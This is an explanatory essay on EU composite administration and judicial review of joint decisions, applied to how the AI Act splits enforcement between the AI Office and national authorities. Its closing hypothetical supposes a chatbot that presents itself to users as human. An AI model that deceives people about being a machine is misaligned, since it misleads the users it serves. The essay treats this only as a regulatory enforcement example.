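# EU composite administration and the enforcement of the AI Act

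## What composite administration means

Composite administration (in German, *Verwaltungsverbund*) is a concept in European administrative law for how EU and member state authorities apply EU law together while remaining legally separate. The German administrative lawyer Eberhard Schmidt-Aßmann gave it its best-known form in the early 2000s. Herwig Hofmann, a scholar of EU administrative law, uses the narrower notion of a composite procedure, a single administrative procedure to which more than one jurisdiction contributes. Lawyers have applied these ideas to medicines, food safety, customs and environmental law. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also divides its enforcement between EU and national bodies. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act.

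### EU bodies, national authorities and two levels of courts

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation and oversees how the member states apply it. Much of that legislation consists of regulations, which bind people and companies throughout the EU without having to be written into national law. Applying them takes inspectors and caseworkers, and the Commission has few of either. In *European administration*, Hofmann compares its size to that of a major city's administration. Most of the daily work therefore falls to national authorities, which each state sets up and runs under its own law.

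The courts also operate on two levels. National courts hear challenges to the decisions of national authorities, while the EU courts in Luxembourg review the acts of EU institutions. Under certain conditions, a person can directly ask the EU courts to strike down an EU act by bringing an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. When a national case raises a question about the meaning or validity of EU law, the national court can make a preliminary reference, which means it sends the question to the Court of Justice and uses the answer to decide the case. This system works poorly for decisions that national and EU authorities have both shaped.

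For supervision, the AI Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems. An AI model is the trained component, such as a large language model. An AI system is the working product around it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The AI Office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency. It supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and go into many systems, as well as certain AI systems. The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states, who advise on the Act and coordinate its application. Market surveillance authorities are national bodies that check AI systems on the market and can restrict or withdraw them.

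### Between direct and indirect administration

For decades, most lawyers described the application of EU law through a model called executive federalism, in which the EU legislates and the member states carry out the law. Under this model, the rule is indirect administration, in which national authorities apply EU law on their own territory, largely under national procedures. The exception is direct administration, in which the EU applies its own law, as when the Commission reviews state subsidies to companies. Cassese's *European Administrative Proceedings* gives the example of the Commission sending its own agents to inspect firms in a competition case.

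Hartmann (2011), in *Europäische Rechtsintegration und kooperative Verwaltungsorganisation*, sets out the treaty basis. Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union obliges the EU and its member states to cooperate loyally, and lawyers derive the states' obligation to implement EU law from this duty. Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU confirms that the states are in principle responsible for implementation. It also gives the Commission, and exceptionally the Council of national ministers, their own powers to ensure that implementation is uniform.

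Much administration falls between the two categories. As Cassese notes, national administrations pay out the European agricultural and social funds under the Commission's supervision. In food safety, the two sides share the tasks. Hofmann (2009), in *Composite Decision Making Procedures in EU Administrative Law*, argues that executive federalism was always a simplification and has moved increasingly far from practice. He also points to Philipp Dann's reading, which stresses that executive federalism is itself cooperative, so the old model and the new concept differ less sharply than a textbook contrast suggests.

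Schmidt-Aßmann's concept starts from this middle ground. His 2005 definition presents the Verbund as an ordering idea, and Jansen (2015) quotes it in the original German in *L'administration composée européenne et internationale*. The Verbund interlocks two principles of organisation, cooperation and hierarchy, to bring about the unity of action that EU law needs. In a later English translation, the participants combine "autonomy, mutual considerateness and the ability to undertake common action".

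In composite administration, a French authority remains French, with its own staff, budget and procedural law, and the Commission remains an EU institution. EU law requires them to inform, consult and assist one another. It also prevails over conflicting national law, and some statutes let the Commission overrule national authorities, but there is no general chain of command. Hartmann observes that the usual tools of a German ministry, such as instructing a subordinate office or taking over its case, no longer quite fit the relation between EU institutions and member states.

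In a longer description from 2004, which Jansen also reproduces, Schmidt-Aßmann calls European administration a compound of information, action and control. In his account, it rests on the national administrations. He puts the direct dealings between the Commission and its national counterparts at the centre, surrounded by the EU's specialised agencies and the committees of national officials that work with the Commission. The outermost ring consists of standard-setting organisations and the private bodies that certify products. No ministry runs these organisations, but their standards and certificates determine in practice which products reach the market.

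Jansen traces the word *Verbund* to the German Federal Constitutional Court, which in its 1993 judgment on the Maastricht Treaty called the EU a *Staatenverbund*, a compound of states that keep their sovereignty. In *International Composite Administration*, von Bogdandy and Dann (2008) distinguish a Verbund from a *Verband*, an association that forms one body. They describe the authorities of a federal state as all belonging to a single body politic, a Verband, whereas those in a Verbund have no such political and legal unity above them.

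In the same article, von Bogdandy and Dann explain why they prefer *Verbund* to more familiar terms. "Network" often refers to informal contacts, which draws attention away from legal rules, and it suggests that nobody is in charge. "Multi-level system" suggests the opposite, command from the top. "Cooperation" would include two authorities that help each other once, while they count only continuous, routine cooperation in the exercise of public authority. *Verbund* therefore adds a lasting legal tie to the idea of cooperation, and unequal power among members to the idea of a network. Hofmann, however, calls much the same structures networks, and Hofmann and Türk concede in *Legal Challenges in EU Administrative Law* that the field's terminology is not yet established.

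### Hofmann's composite procedure

Schmidt-Aßmann describes a whole administrative order, whereas Hofmann looks at individual procedures. Hofmann defines a composite procedure as one with several steps, in which administrative actors from different jurisdictions contribute and one of them makes the final decision. The last element keeps the notion precise, because the final act is either a national act or an EU act, however many authorities contribute.

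Hofmann distinguishes three forms by the direction in which the authorities cooperate. A procedure is vertical if it joins an EU body and a national authority, as when the EU authorises a medicine with input from the member states. It is horizontal if it joins authorities of different member states, as when a tax office assesses value added tax using data from its counterpart abroad. Triangular procedures combine the two, with several national authorities and at least one EU body working on the same case. In his other chapter, Hofmann describes a classification based on which authority makes the final decision. Bottom-up procedures start with a national authority and end with an EU decision, while top-down procedures start with an EU body and end with a national decision. He warns against taking these labels too literally, because many procedures mix the two.

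Hofmann's main claim is that all these procedures essentially consist of gathering and sharing the information needed for a final decision. The first information usually comes from a company's application or complaint. Authorities then ask one another for help in particular cases, file regular reports, carry out inspections or add to permanent databases. In many fields, standing networks have gradually replaced individual requests for help. Through the EU's rapid alert system for food, for example, national authorities, the Commission and the European Food Safety Authority warn one another of unsafe products. An authority that puts information into such a network generally loses control of it, and every other participant can use it. Hofmann credits Schmidt-Aßmann with establishing this view of the subject in a 1996 article.

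The claim draws attention to a part of administration that readers of the final decision never see. But it may understate the effect of some contributions, as in the authorisation of novel foods.

### Novel foods under the 1997 regulation

Regulation 258/97 covered foods that people in the EU had not eaten to any significant degree before it took effect. Chia seeds were one example. In its early years the regulation also covered genetically modified foods, which are the case Hofmann has in mind. A company that wanted to sell such a food applied to the member state where it planned to launch the product and sent the Commission a copy. A food assessment body in that state had three months to write an initial report. The Commission circulated the report to the other member states, and they and the Commission then had sixty days to comment or raise a reasoned objection.

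If nobody objected and the report called for no further assessment, the first state told the company that it could sell the food throughout the EU. If anyone objected, that state could no longer make the decision. The Commission instead drafted a decision, consulted scientific advisers where public health was at stake, and submitted the draft to a committee of member-state representatives.

This procedure fits neither of the older categories, direct and indirect administration. It was not indirect, because any other government could stop the first state from deciding alone, and it was not direct, because the Commission might never decide. When the application was made, nobody could say whether the case would end in a national act or an EU act. In Hofmann's terms, the procedure was triangular. The initial report is a good example of shared information, but an objection also moved the power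 to decide from the national level to the EU level. Schmidt-Aßmann's wider formula, which includes action and control as separate elements, describes this shift better than information alone.

The EU has since replaced the scheme. Under Regulation (EU) 2015/2283, which has applied since 2018, companies apply directly to the Commission, and the European Food Safety Authority carries out the assessment. National representatives still vote on the draft authorisation in committee, so the procedure, though more centralised, remains composite.

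### Does the concept prescribe anything, and does it exclude anything?

An "ordering idea" can be a way to organise what one observes or a view of how things should be. Von Bogdandy and Dann treat the concept as mainly descriptive. They deny that it is a legal term, so no one can go to court over a breach of "composite administration" as such. But they give it some normative weight. They argue that when a treaty already obliges the participants to cooperate, seeing them as parts of a composite supports a stricter reading of that duty, such as a firmer obligation to share information or carry out a programme faithfully. The duty itself must come from Article 4(3) or a similar clause, because the concept creates no obligations of its own.

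The concept gives even less guidance on who should answer for a joint decision. Von Bogdandy and Dann say that they have no recipe for the "gray area" in which responsibility blurs, and that the concept tends to highlight cooperation and efficiency without supplying critical standards. Jansen proposes reforms for national decisions that take effect abroad, such as a bank licence from one member state that allows the bank to operate in another. Only the issuing authority can withdraw such a decision, and only the courts of its own state can review it. Jansen would let authorities elsewhere ask for its withdrawal, and would let an injured third party claim compensation from its own state, which could then recover the money from the issuing state. These proposals are sensible, but they follow from his concern for the third party, and a reader could accept his description of composite administration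 while rejecting all of them.

The complaint that the concept is too broad is stronger. Edoardo Chiti's classification, as summarised by Hofmann and Türk, runs from direct to indirect execution, with bottom-up and top-down procedures in between, and authorities cooperate in all four. Hofmann finds hardly any EU policy area without some cooperation across jurisdictions. If nearly everything is composite, we learn little about any one case by calling it composite. Jansen cites an article by Diana-Urania Galetta whose title asks whether Verwaltungsverbund and related terms name new models of organisation or are only other words for administrative cooperation.

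Von Bogdandy and Dann concede that the concept is "still very broad" but defend it as a way to examine an area that older categories obscure. They limit it to bureaucratic institutions that cooperate continuously to exercise public authority, and the work must extend beyond the internal workings of one organisation. A government's vote in an organisation's own assembly therefore does not qualify, nor does the mere fact that two bodies belong to the United Nations family.

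To show that the concept applies outside the EU, they use it to analyze international bodies. Under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, national authorities issue import and export permits based on international lists. UNESCO's World Heritage Committee alone decides which sites to list, but relies on national and local authorities to protect them. The comparison also shows how the EU differs. EU law claims priority over national law, while elsewhere national constitutions control the domestic effect of international decisions. Direct cooperation between national authorities is common in the EU but rare in the international cases, which also rarely have central courts.

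This is a fair answer to the charge that the concept explains nothing, though the concept's boundaries are loose. Von Bogdandy and Dann count even the passing of national laws to implement labour conventions as composite administration, because ministry officials usually draft the bills. By that test most modern legislation would qualify. Paul Craig, whose contribution Hofmann and Türk also discuss, concludes from the variety of these arrangements that nobody can understand the difficulties of a particular regime without knowing the substantive law that governs it. He still thinks that some conclusions hold across several fields. On that view the concept supplies questions to ask about each statute, chiefly who decides, whose contribution binds whom and where the information comes from.

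Other critics worry more about the system itself than about the breadth of the concept. Hartmann reports a fear, which he associates with Karl-Heinz Ladeur and Christoph Möllers, that the Verbund amounts to a third level of administration, between the states and the EU, that no one can legitimise or control. Matthias Ruffert rejects this, and Hartmann agrees with him, because the powers involved still belong to the EU and the states. They are formally right, since Hofmann confirms that every legal act in the system counts as either national or European and so has an identifiable author. But the authority that signs a decision may have done little more than adopt another authority's findings, so the person affected cannot tell from the signature where a mistake was made.

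## Why courts struggle to review joint decisions

A court reviewing a decision first asks which authority made it. If authorities at two levels of government made the decision together, a court that starts this way can leave part of their work unexamined. The argument that some errors escape review by any court has three premises.

EU and national courts each review only the acts of authorities at their own level. *An Administrative Crack in the EU's Rule of Law* (Brito Bastos, 2020) calls this division "double exclusivity", a term borrowed from the Italian scholar Barbara Marchetti. In the 1987 case Foto-Frost, the Court of Justice held that only it can declare an EU act invalid. The EU courts also cannot annul the act of a national ministry or a region.

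Courts also normally wait until a procedure is over. Under the Court of Justice's 1981 IBM ruling, a company can challenge a measure that sets out an authority's final position, but not the preparatory acts that lead to it. Otherwise judges would rule on questions that the administration had not yet settled. Within one legal system the delay does little harm, because the court that reviews the final decision can also examine every earlier step.

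In a composite procedure, a preparatory act by an authority at the other level, national or EU, may determine the final decision. The court that reviews the final decision cannot review that act, because an authority at the other level adopted it. The courts at that other level will not hear a challenge because the act is only preparatory, so no court reviews an error in it.

This argument is weaker when an EU body contributes to a national decision. A national court that doubts the validity of the EU contribution can ask the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling, and in Grimaldi (1989) the Court accepted such questions even about non-binding acts. *Access to Justice in Composite Procedures for the Implementation of EU Law* (Eliantonio, 2023) therefore considers these procedures the least controversial. When a national authority contributes to an EU decision, the Court of Justice cannot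 send equivalent questions to national courts.

### Borelli: a binding national opinion

Borelli, an Italian olive oil producer, applied for a European agricultural subsidy to build an oil mill. The application went to the region of Liguria, which had to add its opinion and forward the file through the national government to the Commission. Liguria's opinion was unfavourable, so the scheme's rules required the Commission to refuse the subsidy. Borelli asked the Court of Justice to annul the refusal, arguing that Liguria's opinion was unlawful on procedural and substantive grounds.

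In 1992 the Court rejected the action. It had no jurisdiction over a regional authority's opinion, even one that had decided the outcome. Since the opinion bound the Commission, a flaw in it could not affect the validity of the Commission's refusal. Italian courts did not review such opinions either, because Italian law treated them as preparatory acts.

The Court then closed this gap by relying on EU law's guarantee of an effective remedy. National courts must therefore review a binding opinion of this kind on the same terms as any final measure of the same authority, even if national procedural rules forbid it. The Italian rules on which acts can be challenged resembled the Court's own, as Hofmann notes in *Composite Decision Making Procedures in EU Administrative Law*, so the Court was asking national courts to be more generous in allowing challenges than it was itself.

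The Borelli ruling did not settle what happens if the Commission makes its decision before the national court has ruled. In Jeanningros (2020), the Court held that the national case must continue regardless, and that the EU authority should revoke its decision if the national court finds the preparatory act invalid. Eliantonio asks what applicants can do if the Commission refuses to revoke its decision. The Commission may not even know that the national case has ended, because it has no formal channel of communication with national courts.

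### Berlusconi: a proposal the EU authority can reject

According to Brito Bastos, binding national opinions are extremely rare. In most composite procedures that end with an EU decision, the EU authority can depart from what the national authority sends it. The Court of Justice decided in Berlusconi and Fininvest (December 2018) who reviews these procedures.

The case concerned Silvio Berlusconi's qualifying holding in a bank, meaning a block of shares large enough to give him significant influence over it. The national banking supervisor assesses such holdings and proposes a decision, but the European Central Bank (ECB) makes its own assessment and the final decision. The Bank of Italy proposed that the ECB oppose the holding because Berlusconi's conviction for tax fraud meant he no longer met the requirement of good reputation. The ECB agreed. An Italian court then asked the Court of Justice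 which courts could review the Bank of Italy's part in the decision.

The Court held that only the EU courts could review the national proposal, and only after the ECB had made its decision. It relied on the duty of loyal cooperation. The EU legislature had set up a procedure in which national and EU authorities work together, and the Court reasoned that this procedure needed "a single judicial review" to be effective. If national courts reviewed the proposal separately, they might contradict the EU courts on the same case. The ruling therefore relaxed the division between national and EU review, since the EU courts can now examine a national act when they review the EU decision.

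Under Borelli and Berlusconi, which court can hear a case depends on whether the EU authority had discretion. Eliantonio considers this logical because an authority that adopts a flawed proposal shares responsibility for the flaw only if it could have rejected the proposal. However, she doubts that the test is easy to apply. An authority may have discretion over the content of a decision, its form or whether to act at all, and the Court has not used the term consistently. An applicant who goes to a national court may learn years later that only the EU courts could hear the case, and it is unclear what then happens to the time limits.

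### Breaches of national law

Brito Bastos argues that the Berlusconi judgment closed one gap in judicial review by creating another. National authorities follow their own administrative law in their part of a composite procedure, except where EU legislation regulates it. After Berlusconi, national courts can no longer review a national authority's non-binding proposal, and the EU courts review it only against EU law. If the authority broke national law by acting without a quorum, ignoring a conflict of interest or failing to consult an advisory body, no court can correct the mistake.

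A fish farm for non-native species in Portuguese waters, for example, needs the Commission's approval if it could affect the environment of other countries. The Portuguese ministry prepares a draft decision, and Portuguese law gives local authorities a right to be heard. If the ministry ignores a municipality, the draft is unlawful in Portugal. But Portuguese courts may not review the draft, and the EU courts cannot annul the Commission's approval for a breach of Portuguese law.

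Brito Bastos believes that the EU courts could not apply national law when reviewing EU decisions without abandoning basic principles. They have long treated national law as a matter of fact that they have no jurisdiction to apply. If they applied it, the same Commission decision might be valid when the procedure began in one country and invalid when it began in another. EU law is also meant to be an autonomous legal order, whose acts only EU law can invalidate. Giorgio Gaja, whom he cites as an opponent, argued in 2000 that the Court should examine every question relevant to the validity of an EU act, including questions of national law.

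Brito Bastos concedes some partial exceptions. The EU courts do annul decisions because a national authority failed to hear the person affected, since EU law also guarantees the right to be heard. In a case on the EU's terrorist list, the General Court, the EU's lower court, consulted British law to confirm that the Home Secretary was the competent authority. The ECB must also apply national laws that implement EU banking directives. In Berlusconi, the Advocate General advising the Court of Justice thought that this extended the Court's own jurisdiction to those laws.

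The objection therefore concerns a limited set of errors, mainly breaches of national rules that are stricter than EU law. The gap also looks less inevitable than Brito Bastos suggests. When a national opinion is binding, national courts review it under national law, and since Jeanningros their ruling should lead the EU authority to revoke its decision. In those cases, under EU law, the validity of an EU decision may already depend on national law. The Court ruled this out for non-binding proposals by insisting on a single review.

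### Tillack: information without a decision

Hans-Martin Tillack, a journalist for the German magazine *Stern*, reported on alleged fraud in the European Commission. OLAF, the Commission's anti-fraud office, publicly claimed that he had bribed an official for his information. In June 2003 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found that OLAF had no reliable factual basis for the accusation. OLAF nevertheless sent its allegations to Belgian and German prosecutors. In March 2004 the Belgian authorities searched Tillack's home and offices and confiscated his documents and computers.

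As Hofmann recounts, Tillack challenged the search in the Belgian courts. Those courts replied that EU law obliged the Belgian authorities to follow up information from OLAF and that the courts could not check whether it was correct. He also sued in the EU courts, which held that he could not challenge the transfer of the information because the Belgian authorities had remained free to decide whether to investigate. Each level of courts thus treated the other as responsible. The EU courts also refused to stop OLAF from examining the seized documents. They saw no causal link between OLAF's transfer and any harm from its use of the documents, even though OLAF would not have gained access to them without the transfer.

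In November 2007, the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, found unanimously that Belgium had violated Tillack's freedom of expression. The ruling came more than three years after the search. The court relied on the Ombudsman's findings about OLAF's conduct, but it had no jurisdiction over OLAF and ruled only against Belgium.

Tillack's case is the reverse of Borelli's, because the procedure began at EU level and ended with a national measure. On Eliantonio's reading of Grimaldi, the Belgian courts could have asked the Court of Justice about the validity of OLAF's action. If she is right, part of the failure lay with the Belgian courts. But an applicant cannot make a preliminary reference and depends on the national judge to make one.

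### WhatsApp: a binding EU decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets one national authority lead an investigation that concerns several countries. In December 2018, the Irish authority began investigating whether WhatsApp gave people enough information about its use of their data. Two years later, it sent a draft decision to its counterparts in other member states, and some of them objected. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), an EU body in which the national authorities sit together, settled the dispute in July 2021. It found additional infringements and required the Irish authority to increase the fines. The following month, the Irish authority issued its final decision and fined WhatsApp €225 million.

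WhatsApp challenged the Irish decision in Ireland and the Board's decision before the General Court. In December 2022 the General Court dismissed the action against the Board as inadmissible, holding that the Board's decision was only an intermediate act. The Court of Justice disagreed on 10 February 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR* (2026), a press release on the judgment, explains that the Board had definitively settled its position and bound the national authorities. Its decision also concerned WhatsApp directly, because it changed the company's legal position and left those authorities no discretion. Pingen's *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions* (2026) adds that WhatsApp's ability to sue in Ireland as well made no difference. The Court established only that WhatsApp may sue, and sent the case back to the General Court to decide whether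 the company had broken the GDPR.

The judgment extends Borelli's rule for national acts to EU acts. If an authority takes an intermediate step that binds the next decision-maker, the person affected can challenge that step in the first authority's courts. This would not have helped Tillack, because OLAF's information did not bind anyone.

Direct access also has a drawback, which MediaLaws' *Judicial Review in Diagonal Composite Procedures after Case C-97/23* sets out. A company in WhatsApp's position may need to bring two cases, one in a national court and one in the EU courts, and it has only two months to challenge the EU act. Under an older ruling, TWD, a company that clearly could have challenged the EU act in time but did not may lose the right to dispute it in a national court. Waiting for the final national decision, which used to be the natural course, has therefore become risky.

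### Has the Court built a doctrine of unitary protection?

Brito Bastos sees a common principle behind most of these rulings. *Beyond executive federalism* (2018) argues that the EU courts have stopped treating national and EU authorities as separate spheres of power. In composite procedures, the courts treat them as one administration, in which national authorities act as an extension of the Commission. *Judging Composite Decision-Making* (2024) calls the result a doctrine of "Unitary Protection", which covers the right to be heard, the right to a reasoned decision and judicial review.

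The case law before 2026 supports this reading well. When the Commission reduced European Social Fund grants on the proposal of national authorities, it argued that national courts should review the reductions. The EU courts replied that the Commission was legally responsible to the recipient, whoever had made the proposal. The Court of Justice took the same approach in Berlusconi. Borelli fits less well because the Court sent the applicant to a national court, but Brito Bastos explains both rulings by asking which authority had the power to determine the decision's content.

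MediaLaws contrasts this doctrine with the WhatsApp judgment, in which the Court treated the Board's decision and the Irish decision as separate acts and accepted parallel proceedings. Brito Bastos's test still explains much of the outcome if we apply it issue by issue, since the Board decided the disputed points and the Irish authority decided the rest. But the Court gave up the single review it had considered essential in Berlusconi, and now relies on loyal cooperation between the courts to avoid contradictory rulings. The doctrine describes a strong tendency in the case law rather than a settled rule.

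### Acts with no clear author and errors from abroad

All these rulings assume that a judge can tell who did what. Eliantonio lists cases in which this is difficult or impossible. When national and EU officials inspect a company together, their report may not show who was responsible for which finding. In the authorisation of medicines, a coordination group with one representative from each member state tries to settle disagreements. The group is neither an EU body whose acts the EU courts can review nor a national authority. It is therefore less reassuring that every legal act in the system is either national or European, since a body that is neither can shape the outcome.

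Shared databases and alert systems raise a similar difficulty. In Malagutti and Bowland, companies sued the EU for damages after the Commission passed on allegedly false warnings about their products. The EU courts dismissed the claims and left responsibility with the state that had supplied the information. If several countries ban a product after such a warning, the company may have to sue in each of them, as well as in the country where the warning originated. Hofmann adds that once information is circulating in such a network, a person generally cannot have it corrected unless a specific law provides for this or an authority uses it in a final decision.

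Procedures between national authorities alone have their own case law, and the rulings differ. In Berlioz (2017), a case about the exchange of tax information, the Court of Justice allowed a national court to review a foreign authority's contribution, though only for errors of EU law. In 2020, however, it ruled that a person who is refused a visa because another member state objected must challenge the substance of the objection in that other state. Eliantonio suspects that the difference again depends on how much discretion the authorities have, but the Court has not said so.

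### Parliaments and ombudsmen

Parliamentary control is divided in the same way. The European Parliament can question the Commission, and national and regional parliaments can question their own governments, but none of them can follow a composite procedure from beginning to end. Hofmann described this problem in 2009, along with similar limits on ombudsmen. The European Ombudsman can investigate only EU bodies, although many complaints about EU law concern the national authorities that apply it.

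In Tillack's case the Ombudsman identified the error before the search, but the finding was not binding and OLAF ignored it. In 2005 the Ombudsman reported to the European Parliament that OLAF had also made misleading statements during the inquiry. The EU courts hardly mentioned these reports.

European, national and regional ombudsmen have formed a network to pass complaints to whichever office is competent. In 2006 it had almost 90 offices in 31 countries. National and regional ombudsmen can also ask the European Ombudsman how EU law applies to a case. The network spares people the search for the right office, but each ombudsman still examines only one part of the procedure.

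### Hofmann's proposals

Hofmann's most ambitious proposal is to let courts refer questions to one another in every direction. The Court of Justice could ask a national court about a national contribution, and national courts could ask one another. In Borelli, the Court could have asked an Italian court whether Liguria's opinion was lawful and then decided the whole case itself. This would answer Brito Bastos's objection about national law better than any other proposal, because the judges who know that law would apply it. But Brito Bastos points out that it would probably require a change to the EU treaties, which every member state must ratify. He also thinks the proposal would not be enough unless the treaties allowed national law to affect the validity of EU acts.

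Hofmann would also widen the range of acts that people can challenge. He relies on a 2007 case in which the Commission seized a document while inspecting the company Akzo Nobel and placed it in its file. The EU court treated this physical act as a tacit decision to reject the company's claim that the document was confidential legal correspondence. The WhatsApp judgment moves in the direction Hofmann wanted, but it still requires an act to have binding legal effects. A transfer of information like OLAF's would have to count as a tacit decision to be open to challenge, and the EU courts declined to treat OLAF's transfer as one in Tillack's case.

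Hofmann suggests a declaration of illegality for such conduct. The EU courts can already award damages, but where an authority has discretion, the claimant must show a "sufficiently serious" breach of EU law. Hofmann argues that courts that can award damages can also grant the lesser remedy of declaring that an EU body acted unlawfully. This is the most realistic of his proposals because it would need only a change in the case law. A declaration would have given Tillack a ruling against OLAF itself, but it would not return seized documents or correct an error by a national authority.

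His last proposal is an independent agency that would handle complaints while a procedure is still under way, with powers over both national and EU authorities. It could correct false information before anyone acted on it, which a court reviewing final decisions cannot do. Brito Bastos considers a similar idea, joint review boards of national and EU officials that could also apply national law. He acknowledges that such a board would make its own decisions, and that someone would have to determine which court reviews them.

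## Where the AI Office enforces and national authorities assist

The EU legislature can avoid many disputes over judicial review by having one authority make the whole decision. The AI Act does this for general-purpose AI models and for some AI systems, which the AI Office alone supervises. National authorities only assist, but some of that assistance brings back the problems of composite procedures.

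### General-purpose models

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the obligations of model providers, which it entrusts to the AI Office. This power took effect on 2 August 2026. All providers must document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risks", must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyberattacks among these risks.

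The Commission can begin by requesting documents and other information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. For the evaluation, it can demand access to the model, including the source code, and appoint outside experts. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

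Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, refusing access or ignoring a request. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. Article 94 adds the procedural rights of the EU's general law on market surveillance, including the right to a reasoned decision. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

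Outsiders can prompt the Commission to act, but in each case it decides whether to proceed, so this part of the Act comes close to direct administration. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk under Article 90. Its members took office on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. A downstream provider, meaning a company that builds a system on someone else's model, can file a reasoned complaint under Article 89. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers when their own work requires it.

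### Which AI systems the AI Office supervises

The 2024 Act already gave the AI Office powers over AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this competence expressly exclusive and widened it. Article 75(1) now also covers systems whose model comes from a different provider within the same undertaking (broadly, the same corporate group). A chatbot sold by the developer of its model is the typical example of a system the AI Office supervises. If an unrelated company builds a chatbot on that model, a national authority supervises the chatbot and the AI Office supervises the model.

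There are four exceptions, where national authorities remain responsible. The first two are systems related to products under EU product legislation, such as medical devices and toys, and safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. The third is systems used in the administration of justice, although the AI Office still supervises systems meant to influence elections. The fourth is systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, insofar as they fall under Article 74(6). That provision deals only with financial institutions, so the reference looks like a drafting error, which leaves it unclear who supervises systems provided by police and border authorities.

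The AI Office is also exclusively competent for AI systems that constitute or form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the recitals, which give the legislature's reasons, the Commission already supervises them under that law. None of the four exceptions applies to these AI systems.

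In both groups, the AI Office has exclusive competence over the provider and any deployer (an organisation that uses the system) within the same undertaking. National authorities continue to supervise other deployers. For example, if an employer uses a developer's chatbot to rank job applicants, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the employer.

### Inspections, commitments and fines

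Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems. It can open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement. It can ask for information by simple request, which a company is free to ignore, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine. It can also demand the information by binding decision, which the company can challenge in the EU courts.

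AI Office inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the AI Office must apply for it. The national judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question the need for the inspection or demand the AI Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision. The Act itself thus divides review between national and EU courts, and a company that objects to an inspection may have to argue before both.

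During an investigation the company can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding under Article 75b. The AI Office can reopen the case if the company breaks them, if the facts change or if the company supplied misleading information. If no commitments are made binding, the AI Office sends the company preliminary findings before deciding under Article 75c that it has infringed the Act. The fines are the same as in national cases, up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices and up to 3% or €15 million for most other infringements. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate.

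Article 75d guarantees the rights of defence but limits access to the file. The AI Office and the company negotiate the terms of disclosure, and the AI Office sets them if they disagree. The company has no right to see correspondence between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office may disclose what it needs to prove an infringement. The company should therefore see the evidence against it, but might not see the letter from a national authority that started the case.

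### Why member states objected

The recitals justify centralisation by citing the reach of these systems and the need for coherent enforcement. The Commission had also proposed to define the AI Office's enforcement powers itself, in a later implementing act. The member states instead wrote those powers into the regulation, which gave the states a say over each power and its limits.

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the views of 21 governments from February 2026. Austria declared its "strong opposition" to Article 75(1) because the article would override the supervisory structures member states had set up. Finland relayed a Dutch concern that the AI Office would intrude on national powers over law enforcement and the judiciary. Ireland asked how an authority that is independent under national law could carry out inspections at the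 AI Office's request.

Other governments worried about the burden on national authorities. Sweden wanted these authorities to be able to refuse requests for help that would significantly impair their own work. Malta proposed that the AI Office ask them to investigate only where the nature or scale of a case justified it. Malta cited the principle of subsidiarity, under which the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves.

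The final text contains the exceptions for law enforcement and justice, though they are badly drafted. It includes neither Sweden's right of refusal nor Malta's condition. The negotiations also gave the AI Office more freedom. An earlier draft required it to open proceedings whenever it reasonably suspected an infringement, but the governments made this optional, as Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes. The change weakened the position of national authorities, since the AI Office need not investigate even a well-founded suspicion. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

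### What remains composite

Article 75(1b) requires national authorities to cooperate actively with the AI Office and give it the help it needs, including during inspections. If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help, if necessary by calling in the police. Under Article 75a(5), a national authority "may" also carry out an entire inspection on the AI Office's behalf. This wording suggests that it can decline, but the general duty to assist suggests otherwise, so Sweden's question remains open.

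An inspection on the AI Office's behalf is the clearest composite procedure in this part of the Act. National officials collect the evidence under national law, and the AI Office uses it for an EU decision. If the officials break a national rule that is stricter than EU law, the error may be covered by the gap in judicial review that Brito Bastos identified. A national court may be able to rule on the inspection, but the Act does not settle whether the AI Office must then discard the evidence.

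If an investigation requires access to a public authority's data or AI system, the relevant national authority must assist under Article 75(1c), so the AI Office does not examine these materials alone. The AI Office also has duties to the member states. Under Article 75(1d), it must notify the national authority before it restricts a system on that state's market or withdraws it, but the authority cannot veto the measure. Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority of the state where the provider or its representative is based.

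### A national authority suspects a chatbot

Suppose a company sells a chatbot built on its own model, and the Danish market surveillance authority suspects that the chatbot presents itself to users as human. The Act requires providers to design such systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine. The Danish authority cannot itself take enforcement action against the provider, because the AI Office has exclusive competence.

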